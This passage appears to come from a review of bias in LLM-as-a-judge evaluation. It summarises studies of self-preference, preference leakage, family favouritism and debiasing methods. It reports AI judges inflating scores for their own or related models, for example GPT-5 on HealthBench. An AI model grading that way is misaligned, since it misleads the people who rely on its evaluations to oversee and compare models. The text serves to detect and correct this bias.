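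Some errors remained after the vote because the judges shared them. On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to mark as passes. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference on IFEval, but doing so removes some of a benchmark's harder questions.

### Who gained and lost on HealthBench

No program can check whether a reply gives suitable medical advice, so Pombal and colleagues used another majority vote of five models as the reference for HealthBench, this time with GPT-oss-120B instead of GPT-5. For each judge, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score for each model, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all 12 models. The result measures how much a judge favours one model relative to the rest.

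Seven judges raised their own scores and five lowered them. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points, which is the source of the study's headline figure of up to 10 points. GPT-5 raised its score by 4.6 points, Llama 4 Scout by 2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. The five judges that lowered their scores, including the two larger Gemma models, did so by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

The study gives no table of rankings, but adding the shifts to the reference scores shows what each judge's ranking would be. These are eight of the 12 models:

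| Model | Reference score | Gemma 3 4B as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 63.0 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.5 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 65.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 57.1 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 46.9 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 |

With Gemma 3 4B as judge, GPT-5 falls from first to fourth, and Gemma 3 4B rises from tenth to fifth, practically level with GPT-5. With GPT-5 as judge, GPT-5 stays first, its lead grows from 8.2 points to about 14, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtakes Gemma 3 12B.

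Self-preference can explain only part of the 10.9 points. Lenient judges tend to help weak models most, as in the earlier checklist example, and six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. That leaves perhaps 6 to 8 points specific to how Gemma 3 4B judges itself. Few people would choose such a small model to grade medical advice, so GPT-5's 4.6 points probably matter more in practice. No other judge overrated GPT-5 by more than 1.9 points.

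GPT-5 disagreed with the reference on about 14% of verdicts, and the published counts imply that fewer than a fifth of those disagreements were lenient. So it mostly erred by being too harsh, and much of its bonus may come from being less harsh on itself than on other models. The self-preference ratio counts only lenient errors, so it can indicate the opposite bias from the scores. For example, Llama 4 Scout's ratio of 0.80 on HealthBench suggests that it is hard on itself, yet its own score still rose by 2.6 points relative to the others.

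### Deductions, length and subject

Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge may be more reluctant to penalise its own reply for a fault than to withhold credit for something missing. The difference was small. After controlling for subject and conversation difficulty, a criterion that deducted points raised the odds of a lenient error by about 8% more on the judge's own replies than on other models' replies.

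The subject of the criterion mattered more. The extra odds of a lenient error on the judge's own reply were roughly twice as high for criteria about emergency referrals as for criteria with no assigned theme, though the uncertainty is wide. Whether a reply sends someone to hospital urgently enough is partly a matter of opinion, and a judge that wrote the reply has presumably already settled on that level of urgency. Judges showed comparatively little self-preference on criteria about accuracy or following instructions, perhaps because these are easier to check against the text.

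The evidence on length is weaker. When Pombal and colleagues grouped criteria by length, the shortest and longest had the highest ratios. Very short criteria may leave too much unsaid, and long ones may combine several requirements, so both give the judge more room to interpret. But the statistical model showed no effect of length. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the model could detect only a steady rise or fall and would miss a pattern where both extremes are worse than the middle.

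### What a vote of models can establish

The HealthBench experiment shows that changing the judge can change the ranking even when the replies and criteria stay the same, and that general leniency doesn't explain the change. It can't show which judge was right. If GPT-5 correctly accepts a piece of advice that most of the five reference models wrongly reject, the study counts that correct verdict as an error in GPT-5's own favour. This is especially likely with GPT-5's own replies, since it draws on the same knowledge to write and grade them.

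Several checks still make simple disagreement a less likely explanation. GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench was 1.54, and it stayed between 1.30 and 1.46 on criteria that both GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had failed according to the reference. Removing a model related to GPT-5 from the reference vote raised the ratio to 1.67, so the original reference may have hidden some of the bias. GPT-5 also favoured its own code on LiveCodeBench, where tests determine whether the code is correct. Doctors' verdicts on the same replies would still be the most direct way to separate favouritism from better medical knowledge.

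Some HealthBench scores would be wrong even if the grader judged every criterion correctly, because some of the criteria are flawed. While adapting 79 conversations for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found original criteria that deducted 8 points for desirable first aid, and a pair that awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark rather than from translation or differences between countries.

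### Which model did the grading?

Two versions of HealthBench use different judge models, so their scores aren't safely comparable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's original version uses GPT-4.1, and that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors'. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public software version of the test, uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default.

HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 as its grader, so an OpenAI model grades its own answers as well as those of competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for doctors. If GPT-5.4 overscored its own answers as much as GPT-5 did on the original benchmark, that alone could explain its lead over both. It would not explain the lead of more than 15 points over doctors that GPT-5.4 achieved in the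 ChatGPT for Clinicians product, where it scored 59.0. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 has the same bias, but its 1.1-point lead over Claude is too small to rule out bias as the cause.

Secondary sources can omit which model graded the responses. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard, for example, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first but describes the method only as OpenAI's official scoring approach.

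Hisada and colleagues disclose much more. They name their main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, and a second one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they tested nine grader configurations against 997 verdicts settled by doctors. Qwen3.8-27B agreed most closely with the doctors, with a balanced F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it is also one of the 18 models on their leaderboard, and six others are Qwen models or derived from them. The doctors had graded replies from commercial models, none from Qwen3.8-27B, so the test shows that the grader is fairly accurate on other models' replies, but it doesn't show whether the grader is equally strict with its own.

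## Judges grading models trained on their own outputs

A leaderboard can avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking, but some of the ranked models may have been trained on the judge's outputs. Developers often have a strong language model write thousands of example answers, then train a smaller model to imitate them. If the strong model later acts as judge, it may score the smaller model's answers higher because they resemble its own.

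Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this bias its name. They call the model that wrote the training answers the generator and the model trained on them the student. The judge can be related to the generator in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and probably share much of their design and training data.

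Judges often grade models trained on outputs from the judge or a related model. GPT-4 was the judge for AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and all three ranked models that had learned from GPT outputs, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a form of contamination, although new test questions would not remove it.

### Three versions of the same student

To isolate the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, so the three versions of each student model differed only in the source of their training answers. Both students started with no earlier training in following instructions, since that training often includes other models' outputs.

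The generators then served as judges, comparing two versions of a student at a time on the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score (PLS) for two models is:

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

These are the win rates for two of the Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0:

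| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%, and Gemini's student averages 54.05%. Each judge gives its own student 9.15 points more than that student's average, which is 19.9% above the average for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% above it for Gemini's. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. Each judge ranked its own student first, so the choice of judge decided the winner.

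Both judges saw answers from the same two students, so a difference in the students' quality can't explain the score. But the score doesn't show how much of the bias came from each judge. It would be about the same if Gemini strongly favoured its student and GPT-4o were neutral. Three people also compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini was the most biased judge when measured against their majority votes, and Llama was the least.

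The next table averages the scores over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
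| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Two of the pairs show almost no leakage. This may be because neither judge favours its own student, or because the two students write so similarly that both judges favour them equally. The amount of leakage measured also depends on the judge's instructions. Rewording them raised the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

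### Closer relations, larger scores

Li and colleagues tested the other relations with Mistral students and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For inheritance, they had the first Mistral students write answers and trained new Mistral students on those, so the judges had written none of the new students' training answers. For family relations, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but other GPT and Gemini models judged the students.

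| Relation of judge to generator | Judges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on judge's answers, same prompts reused | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on judge's answers, new prompts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

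The bias hardly weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. This matters because a developer can buy or download training data without knowing which model it originally came from. The low score for the older series is harder to interpret because those judges are also weaker. A judge that often guesses gives both students about 50%, which pushes the score towards zero regardless of how the models are related.

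The score rose with the share of the generator's answers in the training data. Li and colleagues tried shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, filling the rest with human-written answers or answers from various models, and found no safe threshold.

The score depended heavily on how the student learned. It was the 23.6% above when the student imitated the generator's answers. It fell to 5.2% when the student learned first from human-written answers and then from GPT-4o's or Gemini's picks of the better of two existing responses. It was −2.7% when the student only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt. Most of the leakage therefore seems to come from copying the generator's text, and much less from learning its preferences.

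### Why judges don't notice their students

Self-preference is at least partly linked to a judge's ability to recognise its own text. Li and colleagues tested whether judges could also recognise their students' text, and the judges did poorly. Given two responses, GPT-4o correctly identified its student's 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%; guessing would give 50%. Llama's result is far enough below chance to suggest that it could distinguish the responses to some extent but associated the wrong one with its student.

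The students' responses differed enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to identify which of the three had written a response with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. A judge can apparently be influenced by these differences without being able to say where they come from, so asking it whether it knows the author doesn't test for leakage. Li and colleagues consider preference leakage harder to detect than self-preference, partly for this reason and partly because most developers don't disclose whose outputs they trained on, whereas anyone can see when a judge is grading itself.

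To find out which features mattered, the researchers had a small Qwen model rewrite the responses before judging. For GPT and Gemini, removing distinctive style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut the score from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2%, respectively. About half or more of the leakage remained after each kind of rewriting. Part of each reduction may come from the rewriting itself, since it gives both responses some of the Qwen model's traits.

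Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good. But a judge can also favour a model on questions with a single right answer if the judge and the model tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses multiple-choice questions.

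Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy predicts. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models assign to option o. Their observed agreement is the chance that they would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its probabilities:

observed = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(o) × p₂(o)

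For the expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. If the models are independent and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, then on questions with n options:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models assign average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the correct answer on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right 56% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 2% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.58. If they actually agree 79% of the time, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. CAPA is zero when models agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement.

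Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models answered each question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The answers with options gave the CAPA values and the models' accuracy. The judges marked the answers without options right or wrong, without an answer key.

Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across the nine judges, CAPA correlated with the judge's scores at 0.84 on average.

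Much of that correlation comes from capability, because a weak model has less in common with a strong judge and also deserves lower scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which compare the parts of CAPA and the scores that accuracy doesn't predict. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, and all nine were statistically significant. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain. The control isn't perfect, because the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, while the judges graded free-form answers.

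Shared mistakes are the most likely cause of the inflated scores, since a judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. An answer key would probably prevent most of these errors, but it would do little about the judge's stylistic preferences on open-ended questions.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A judge from a different company may therefore be less independent of the models it grades than one might expect.

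### Four model families judging one another

A shared developer is the easiest relation between a judge and a model for outsiders to see. In the checklist experiments, all 12 judges were more lenient towards failures on IFEval by related models than by unrelated ones. *Who Judges Matters* tested whether judges prefer models from their own family in pairwise comparisons, using open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. According to the paper, no judge graded its own text.

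The study used a crossed design, in which every judge evaluates the same full set of candidates. It covered 194 prompts and the six possible pairings of the four families. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A verdict that changed with the order counted as half a win for each side.

The better way to measure family preference is to compare how different judges treat the same candidate. The paper shows that comparing how one judge treats its own family with how it treats the others is misleading, because a strong family deserves more wins from every judge. In the table, "support" is the average share of the vote. The third column is calculated from the others, given that each judge's support for the four families adds up to 200%.

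| Family | Support from its own family's judge | That judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for this family | Naive difference | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Yi's judge favoured its own family as much as Qwen's did. By the naive measure, Qwen looks very biased, while Yi looks unbiased because its answers were the weakest of the four families'. The naive differences had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

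Judge j's support for candidate c can be written as 0.5 + b + g, where b is the candidate's general strength and g is specific to that judge and candidate. The naive difference for a family is 4/3 × (b + g), which includes general strength, while the corrected difference is 4/3 × g. The leakage score of Li and colleagues avoids the naive measure's error because it also compares two judges on the same student.

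On average, a model family got 6.7 points more support from its own judge than from the others. Two human annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the same-family effect practically unchanged. Their agreement was only moderate, so small differences in quality could still explain part of the effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. The judges' average perplexity was about 2 on answers from their own family and about 4 on other families' answers. Adding this familiarity to the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61%. The paper does not claim that familiarity caused that share of the effect, since something else could make text both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated by it.

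The size of the effect depends on the setup. It fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, and ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis. The order of the answers affected 55.4% of the verdicts, and counting those as ties dilutes any preference. Among the consistent verdicts, the difference was 21.1 points, but these aren't a representative sample because Qwen contributed many more of them than Gemma.

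All four families are open and were fairly old by 2026. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on commercial models. They had experts rate nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts. After accounting for answer quality and how severely each judge marks, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of related models.

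### Scores for 54,000 image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used a larger crossed design with models that can process images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. All 12 then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores. Unlike the judges in the four-family study, these models also scored their own captions.

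Koyama and colleagues averaged the scores into a table with a row for each captioning model and a column for each judge. They first rescaled every column to the same mean and spread, so that harsh and lenient judges became comparable. They then rescaled every row in the same way to remove differences in caption quality. Each resulting value shows how far a judge's score for a model's captions is above or below the other judges' scores, in standard deviations.

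All 12 models rated their own captions above the average for the panel, with and without references. The models also showed signs of favoring related models. Four of them are built on Qwen language models, and nine of the 12 ratings these four gave one another were above average. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had more. One of the four, Molmo, comes from a different developer, so a shared base model may matter even across companies.

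LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its two successors, LLaVA-NeXT (by 1.40 standard deviations) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT is publicly known to reuse some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the part that links the image network to the language model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, but Koyama and colleagues couldn't determine whether these two models share training data or have similar designs, because the companies keep those details secret.

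These numbers measure how unusual a judge's score is, not how many marks it adds. In a row of 12 scores, no value can exceed about 3.3 after rescaling. InternVL2.5's score for itself was 3.02, so it was almost alone in rating its captions so highly, though the gap in marks could still be small. A single extreme judge can also distort a row. Leaving out LLaVA-1.5, which had rated Qwen2.5-VL very low, raised Qwen2.5-VL's score for itself from 0.49 to 0.93.

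### How large is family preference?

A more recent experiment, Garg (2026), *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, published in November, found less favouritism. Language models trained to have different characters evaluated the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family, much as Li's judges failed to recognise their students.

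This conflicts with the other studies less than it first seems to. Suppose that each judge adds x points to the win rate of its own side. With two evenly matched students, the leakage score is then about 2x, because it combines both judges' favouritism. In the four-family design, the corrected difference is 4/3 of x. On that rough conversion, the results are:

| Relation | Reported result | Approximate points added by one judge |
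|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% | 12 |
| Judge is from the same series as the generator | 8.9% | 4.5 |
| Judge is from the same family as the candidate | 6.7 points | 5 |
| Judge is from an older series than the generator | 2.8% | 1.4 |

The studies used different models and questions, so only the large differences between their results mean much. Belonging to the judge's model family alone seems to add a few points to a model's score, while training on the judge's own answers adds perhaps twice as much. Even a few points can decide a ranking. In a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard from May 2026, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points.

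### When developers don't disclose their training data

Outsiders usually know a model's developer and often its base model, so they can spot many family relations. They are least likely to know whether a model was trained on the judge's answers, which is the relation with the largest measured effect.

One option is to look for traces in the model's behaviour. Anyone who can query both the judge and the candidate can calculate CAPA from their answers to multiple-choice questions. If probabilities aren't available, each model's chosen option can count as 1 and the others as 0. A high value is a good reason to distrust that judge on questions without an answer key. Capable models tend to make similar mistakes anyway, so a high value isn't evidence that one model trained on the other's outputs.

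*Who Judges Matters* recommends recording the probability the judge assigns to each candidate's answers. These probabilities are easy to get from open models but often impossible to get from commercial ones. Unusually high probability (low perplexity) is a warning sign that the judge's bias may be inflating the score, though clear, conventional writing can also lower perplexity.

A classifier like the BERT model might identify the source of a student's style. Li and colleagues suggest using one to adjust scores, but their classifier had examples from all three students and only needed to choose among them. An outsider would have to consider every model that could have written the student's training data, including mixtures and intermediate students.

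Comparing a judge's ranking with one based on human votes is more direct. Li and colleagues did this for Vicuna, which is publicly known to have been trained on GPT outputs. Its three versions ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Three related models are very little evidence, and GPT-4 might have overrated them for some other reason, such as the length of their answers.

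Telling the judge to be impartial doesn't seem to help. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model than wrongly rejected it, using human-labelled comparisons involving models such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The difference was 17.8 points with ordinary instructions and 18.3 with instructions to be impartial.

An outsider can use the crossed design without knowing what any model was trained on, by giving the same outputs to several judges and checking whether one of them scores a particular model unusually high. However, the design only detects bias that the judges don't share. If a student and every judge were trained on GPT-4o's answers, the judges might all overrate the student by the same amount, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the bias.

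## Checking a ranking by changing the judge

Testers can check a ranking without collecting new human ratings by scoring the same outputs with a different judge. They can also change a feature of the outputs that shouldn't affect the score, then have the same judge score them again. This second method can sometimes reveal an error that all the judges share, which changing the judge can't.

### An image benchmark graded twice

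*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators that combine several reference images, for example by putting the outfit from one photograph on the person in another. For each of the 2,390 cases, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Gemini then answered the questions for every generator's image, and the overall score is a weighted share of the "yes" answers.

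A Google model was therefore judging two of Google's own generators, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. To see whether this mattered, Zheng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer the same questions about the same images. These are the results for the six proprietary generators:

| Generator | Developer | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.4 | −2.4 |
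| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.2 | −3.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.4 | −2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.7 | −4.1 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.5 | −2.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.2 | −2.3 |

The top three stayed in the same order. Seedream 5.0 fell from fourth to sixth, and the two models below it each moved up a place.

The most convincing result is GPT-Image-2's 3.7-point lead over Nano Banana Pro with Gemini as the judge. If Gemini favours Google's generators, the true lead is larger, so family preference can't explain why GPT-Image-2 came first. The 5.2-point lead with GPT-5.4 as the judge would have been much weaker evidence on its own, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-Image-2 come from the same developer. A second judge is therefore most useful when it comes from the developer of the leader's closest rival.

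The order of the next three models remains unknown. They are 1.3 points apart with one judge and 0.8 with the other. Seedream 4.0 and 5.0 also changed places with the same judge, in one of three repeat runs on a single task. Those runs used newly generated images, so some of the variation came from the generators. Grading the same images twice with the same judge would isolate the judge's randomness. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another image benchmark, includes a rerun of this kind alongside its tests of alternative judges.

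GPT-5.4 answered the questions that Gemini had written. If those questions focus on things Google's generators do well, both judges will give Google higher scores. Human auditors found 98.75% of a sample of the questions valid, but valid questions can still favour one system.

The test images are another possible source of shared bias, because 29% of the references came from Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-1.5, which are both in the ranking. The effect seems small. When Zheng and colleagues replaced real references with Nano Banana Pro's versions in 100 cases, that model's lead over Seedream 5.0 grew only from 4.1 to 4.3 points.

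### Reading a table of judges by models

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the judge's family has little influence on the scores. A closer look at the table gives some idea of how much it could have. The method is to remove each judge's general severity and each model's general quality from the scores, then look at what remains:

remainder = score − judge's average − model's average + overall average

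The overall average goes back in because the two subtractions remove it twice. Koyama and colleagues did something similar with image captions, but they also rescaled the scores, whereas plain subtraction keeps the result in points. Here is the calculation for the top two generators:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 85.1 | 81.2 | 83.15 |
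| Judge's average | 86.95 | 83.8 | 85.375 |

GPT-5.4's remainder for GPT-Image-2 is 86.4 − 83.8 − 87.6 + 85.375, or about +0.4. Gemini's remainder for Nano Banana Pro is also +0.4, and the other two are −0.4. The remainders are positive where the judge and generator share a developer, which is the pattern family preference would produce.

A remainder understates the bias behind it, because a biased score also raises the averages that the formula subtracts. If one judge adds x points to one model in a table of J judges and N models, the remainder in that cell is:

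x × (1 − 1/J) × (1 − 1/N)

In a two-by-two table, the remainder is a quarter of the bias x, so a remainder of 0.4 could come from a bias of 1.5 points. The two leads, 5.2 and 3.7, also differ by 1.5 points. In a table with 12 judges and 12 models, the remainder would be 84% of x.

The four remainders in a two-by-two table always have the same size, so they can't show which judge is responsible. GPT-5.4 may have added 1.5 points to GPT-Image-2, in which case the true lead is 3.7, or Gemini may have added 1.5 points to Nano Banana Pro, in which case the true lead is 5.2. If both judges also overrated GPT-Image-2 by 6 points, the remainders would be the same, but Nano Banana Pro would be the better model.

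Models unrelated to either judge can help separate the first two explanations. Switching the judge from Gemini to GPT-5.4 lowered the scores of OpenAI's two generators by an average of 2.4 points, Google's by 3.4 and ByteDance's by 3.2. Google's scores fell about as much as those of the unrelated ByteDance models, while OpenAI's fell less, so any bias towards a judge's own company would seem to be in GPT-5.4. But the drops for the two ByteDance models differed by 1.8 points, more than the gaps between the company averages, and two models per company are too few to settle the question.

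The scores for separate parts of the checklist are also evidence against a simple family preference. GPT-5.4 was much stricter than Gemini about unrequested changes. On this part, it lowered the scores of five of the six proprietary models by 5.6 to 8.4 points but lowered GPT-Image-1.5's by only 0.6, which accounts for much of that model's rise in the ranking. GPT-Image-2, also from OpenAI, lost 7.9 points, so a simple preference for OpenAI's models would not explain the difference. More likely, GPT-Image-1.5's unrequested changes were obvious enough that Gemini had already penalised them, since it had given the model only 56.8 on this part.

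### When averaging judges helps

A panel's bias towards a model is the average of its judges' biases. As with translation metrics, averaging therefore reduces the biases that the judges don't share and keeps the ones they do.

Most panels have some of each. Let σ be the typical size of one judge's bias towards a model, and ρ the correlation between two judges' biases. For J judges, the typical size of the panel's bias is:

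σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

If each judge has a typical bias of 4 points and the biases are uncorrelated, averaging five judges reduces the typical bias to 1.8 points. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 3.1, and a hundred judges only to 2.8. Adding a judge from a different line of models can help more than adding several similar ones, but unrelated judges may be hard to find, given the evidence that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

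Tuning a system to an evaluator makes the problem worse. Optimising a translation system for one metric also distorted its scores on related metrics. Averaging the scores of four speech predictors did not protect against distortion when the optimisation included all four.

Panels often include models that are also in the ranking. If all ten ranked models are judges and each adds 5 points to its own score, every model's average rises by half a point and the order doesn't change. If only three of the ten are judges, those three gain an advantage over the other seven.

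Excluding each judge from scoring its own model removes this advantage but can create another. Suppose one of three judges scores every model 6 points lower than the other two do. Excluding that judge only for its own model raises that model's average by 2 points. Testers should therefore correct for each judge's severity before excluding any scores.

A large panel can still be less accurate than a correction fitted on a small amount of human data. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that one such correction, fitted on five human-labelled datasets, had a maximum error of 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

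### Moving each judge towards the consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel's average to correct its individual judges. The method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, is trained without human ratings. Ten language models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs, giving 450,000 verdicts.

The method modifies Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them:

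new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed, here at 32. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. UDA trains a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network's inputs are how similar the two answers are to each other and how similar each is to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. A comparison can therefore count for less when the judge seems to be rewarding answers that resemble its own. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

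Zhang and colleagues then applied the trained network to 100 new prompts for which they had human preferences. The judges' average correlation with the human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own models ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better than either, with a correlation of 0.89. Anyone who already has verdicts from all ten judges would do better to average them than to rely on one corrected judge. UDA may be more useful to a team that trains the correction once and then runs a single judge. The test used the same ten judges as the training, though, so it is weak evidence of how well the correction would work for a new judge.

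Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can make a well-calibrated judge slightly worse. In their simplified model, the correction moves each judge's bias part of the way towards the panel's average. Suppose three judges' scores for a model are off by −6, 0 and +9 points, an average bias of +1. Moving each bias halfway to the average gives −2.5, +0.5 and +5. The total error falls from 15 points to 8, but the judge that was exactly right is now off by half a point.

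The gain depends on some biases being positive and others negative. If the three judges are off by 0, +3 and +9, their average bias is +4, and moving each judge halfway to that average changes the biases to +2, +3.5 and +6.5. The judges agree much more closely, but their total error is still 12 points, and the only accurate judge has become biased.

Agreement between judges can increase while accuracy falls. In another version of UDA, Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer. The judges' ratings then agreed slightly more closely than under the full method, but their correlation with human rankings dropped to 0.51, below the 0.65 they had started with. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". In regrading generally, agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that either is right.

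### A weighted panel for captions

Koyama and colleagues built Pomms, a panel that scores image captions and gives some judges more weight than others. They added models one at a time and fitted the weights to existing human ratings of 26,382 captions, so the panel needs no new human ratings.

Their preferred panel combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2. When each of these models judged alone, it scored its own captions between 1.05 and 3.03 standard deviations above the average for all the judges. The panel's scores for the same five models ranged from −0.90 to +0.67.

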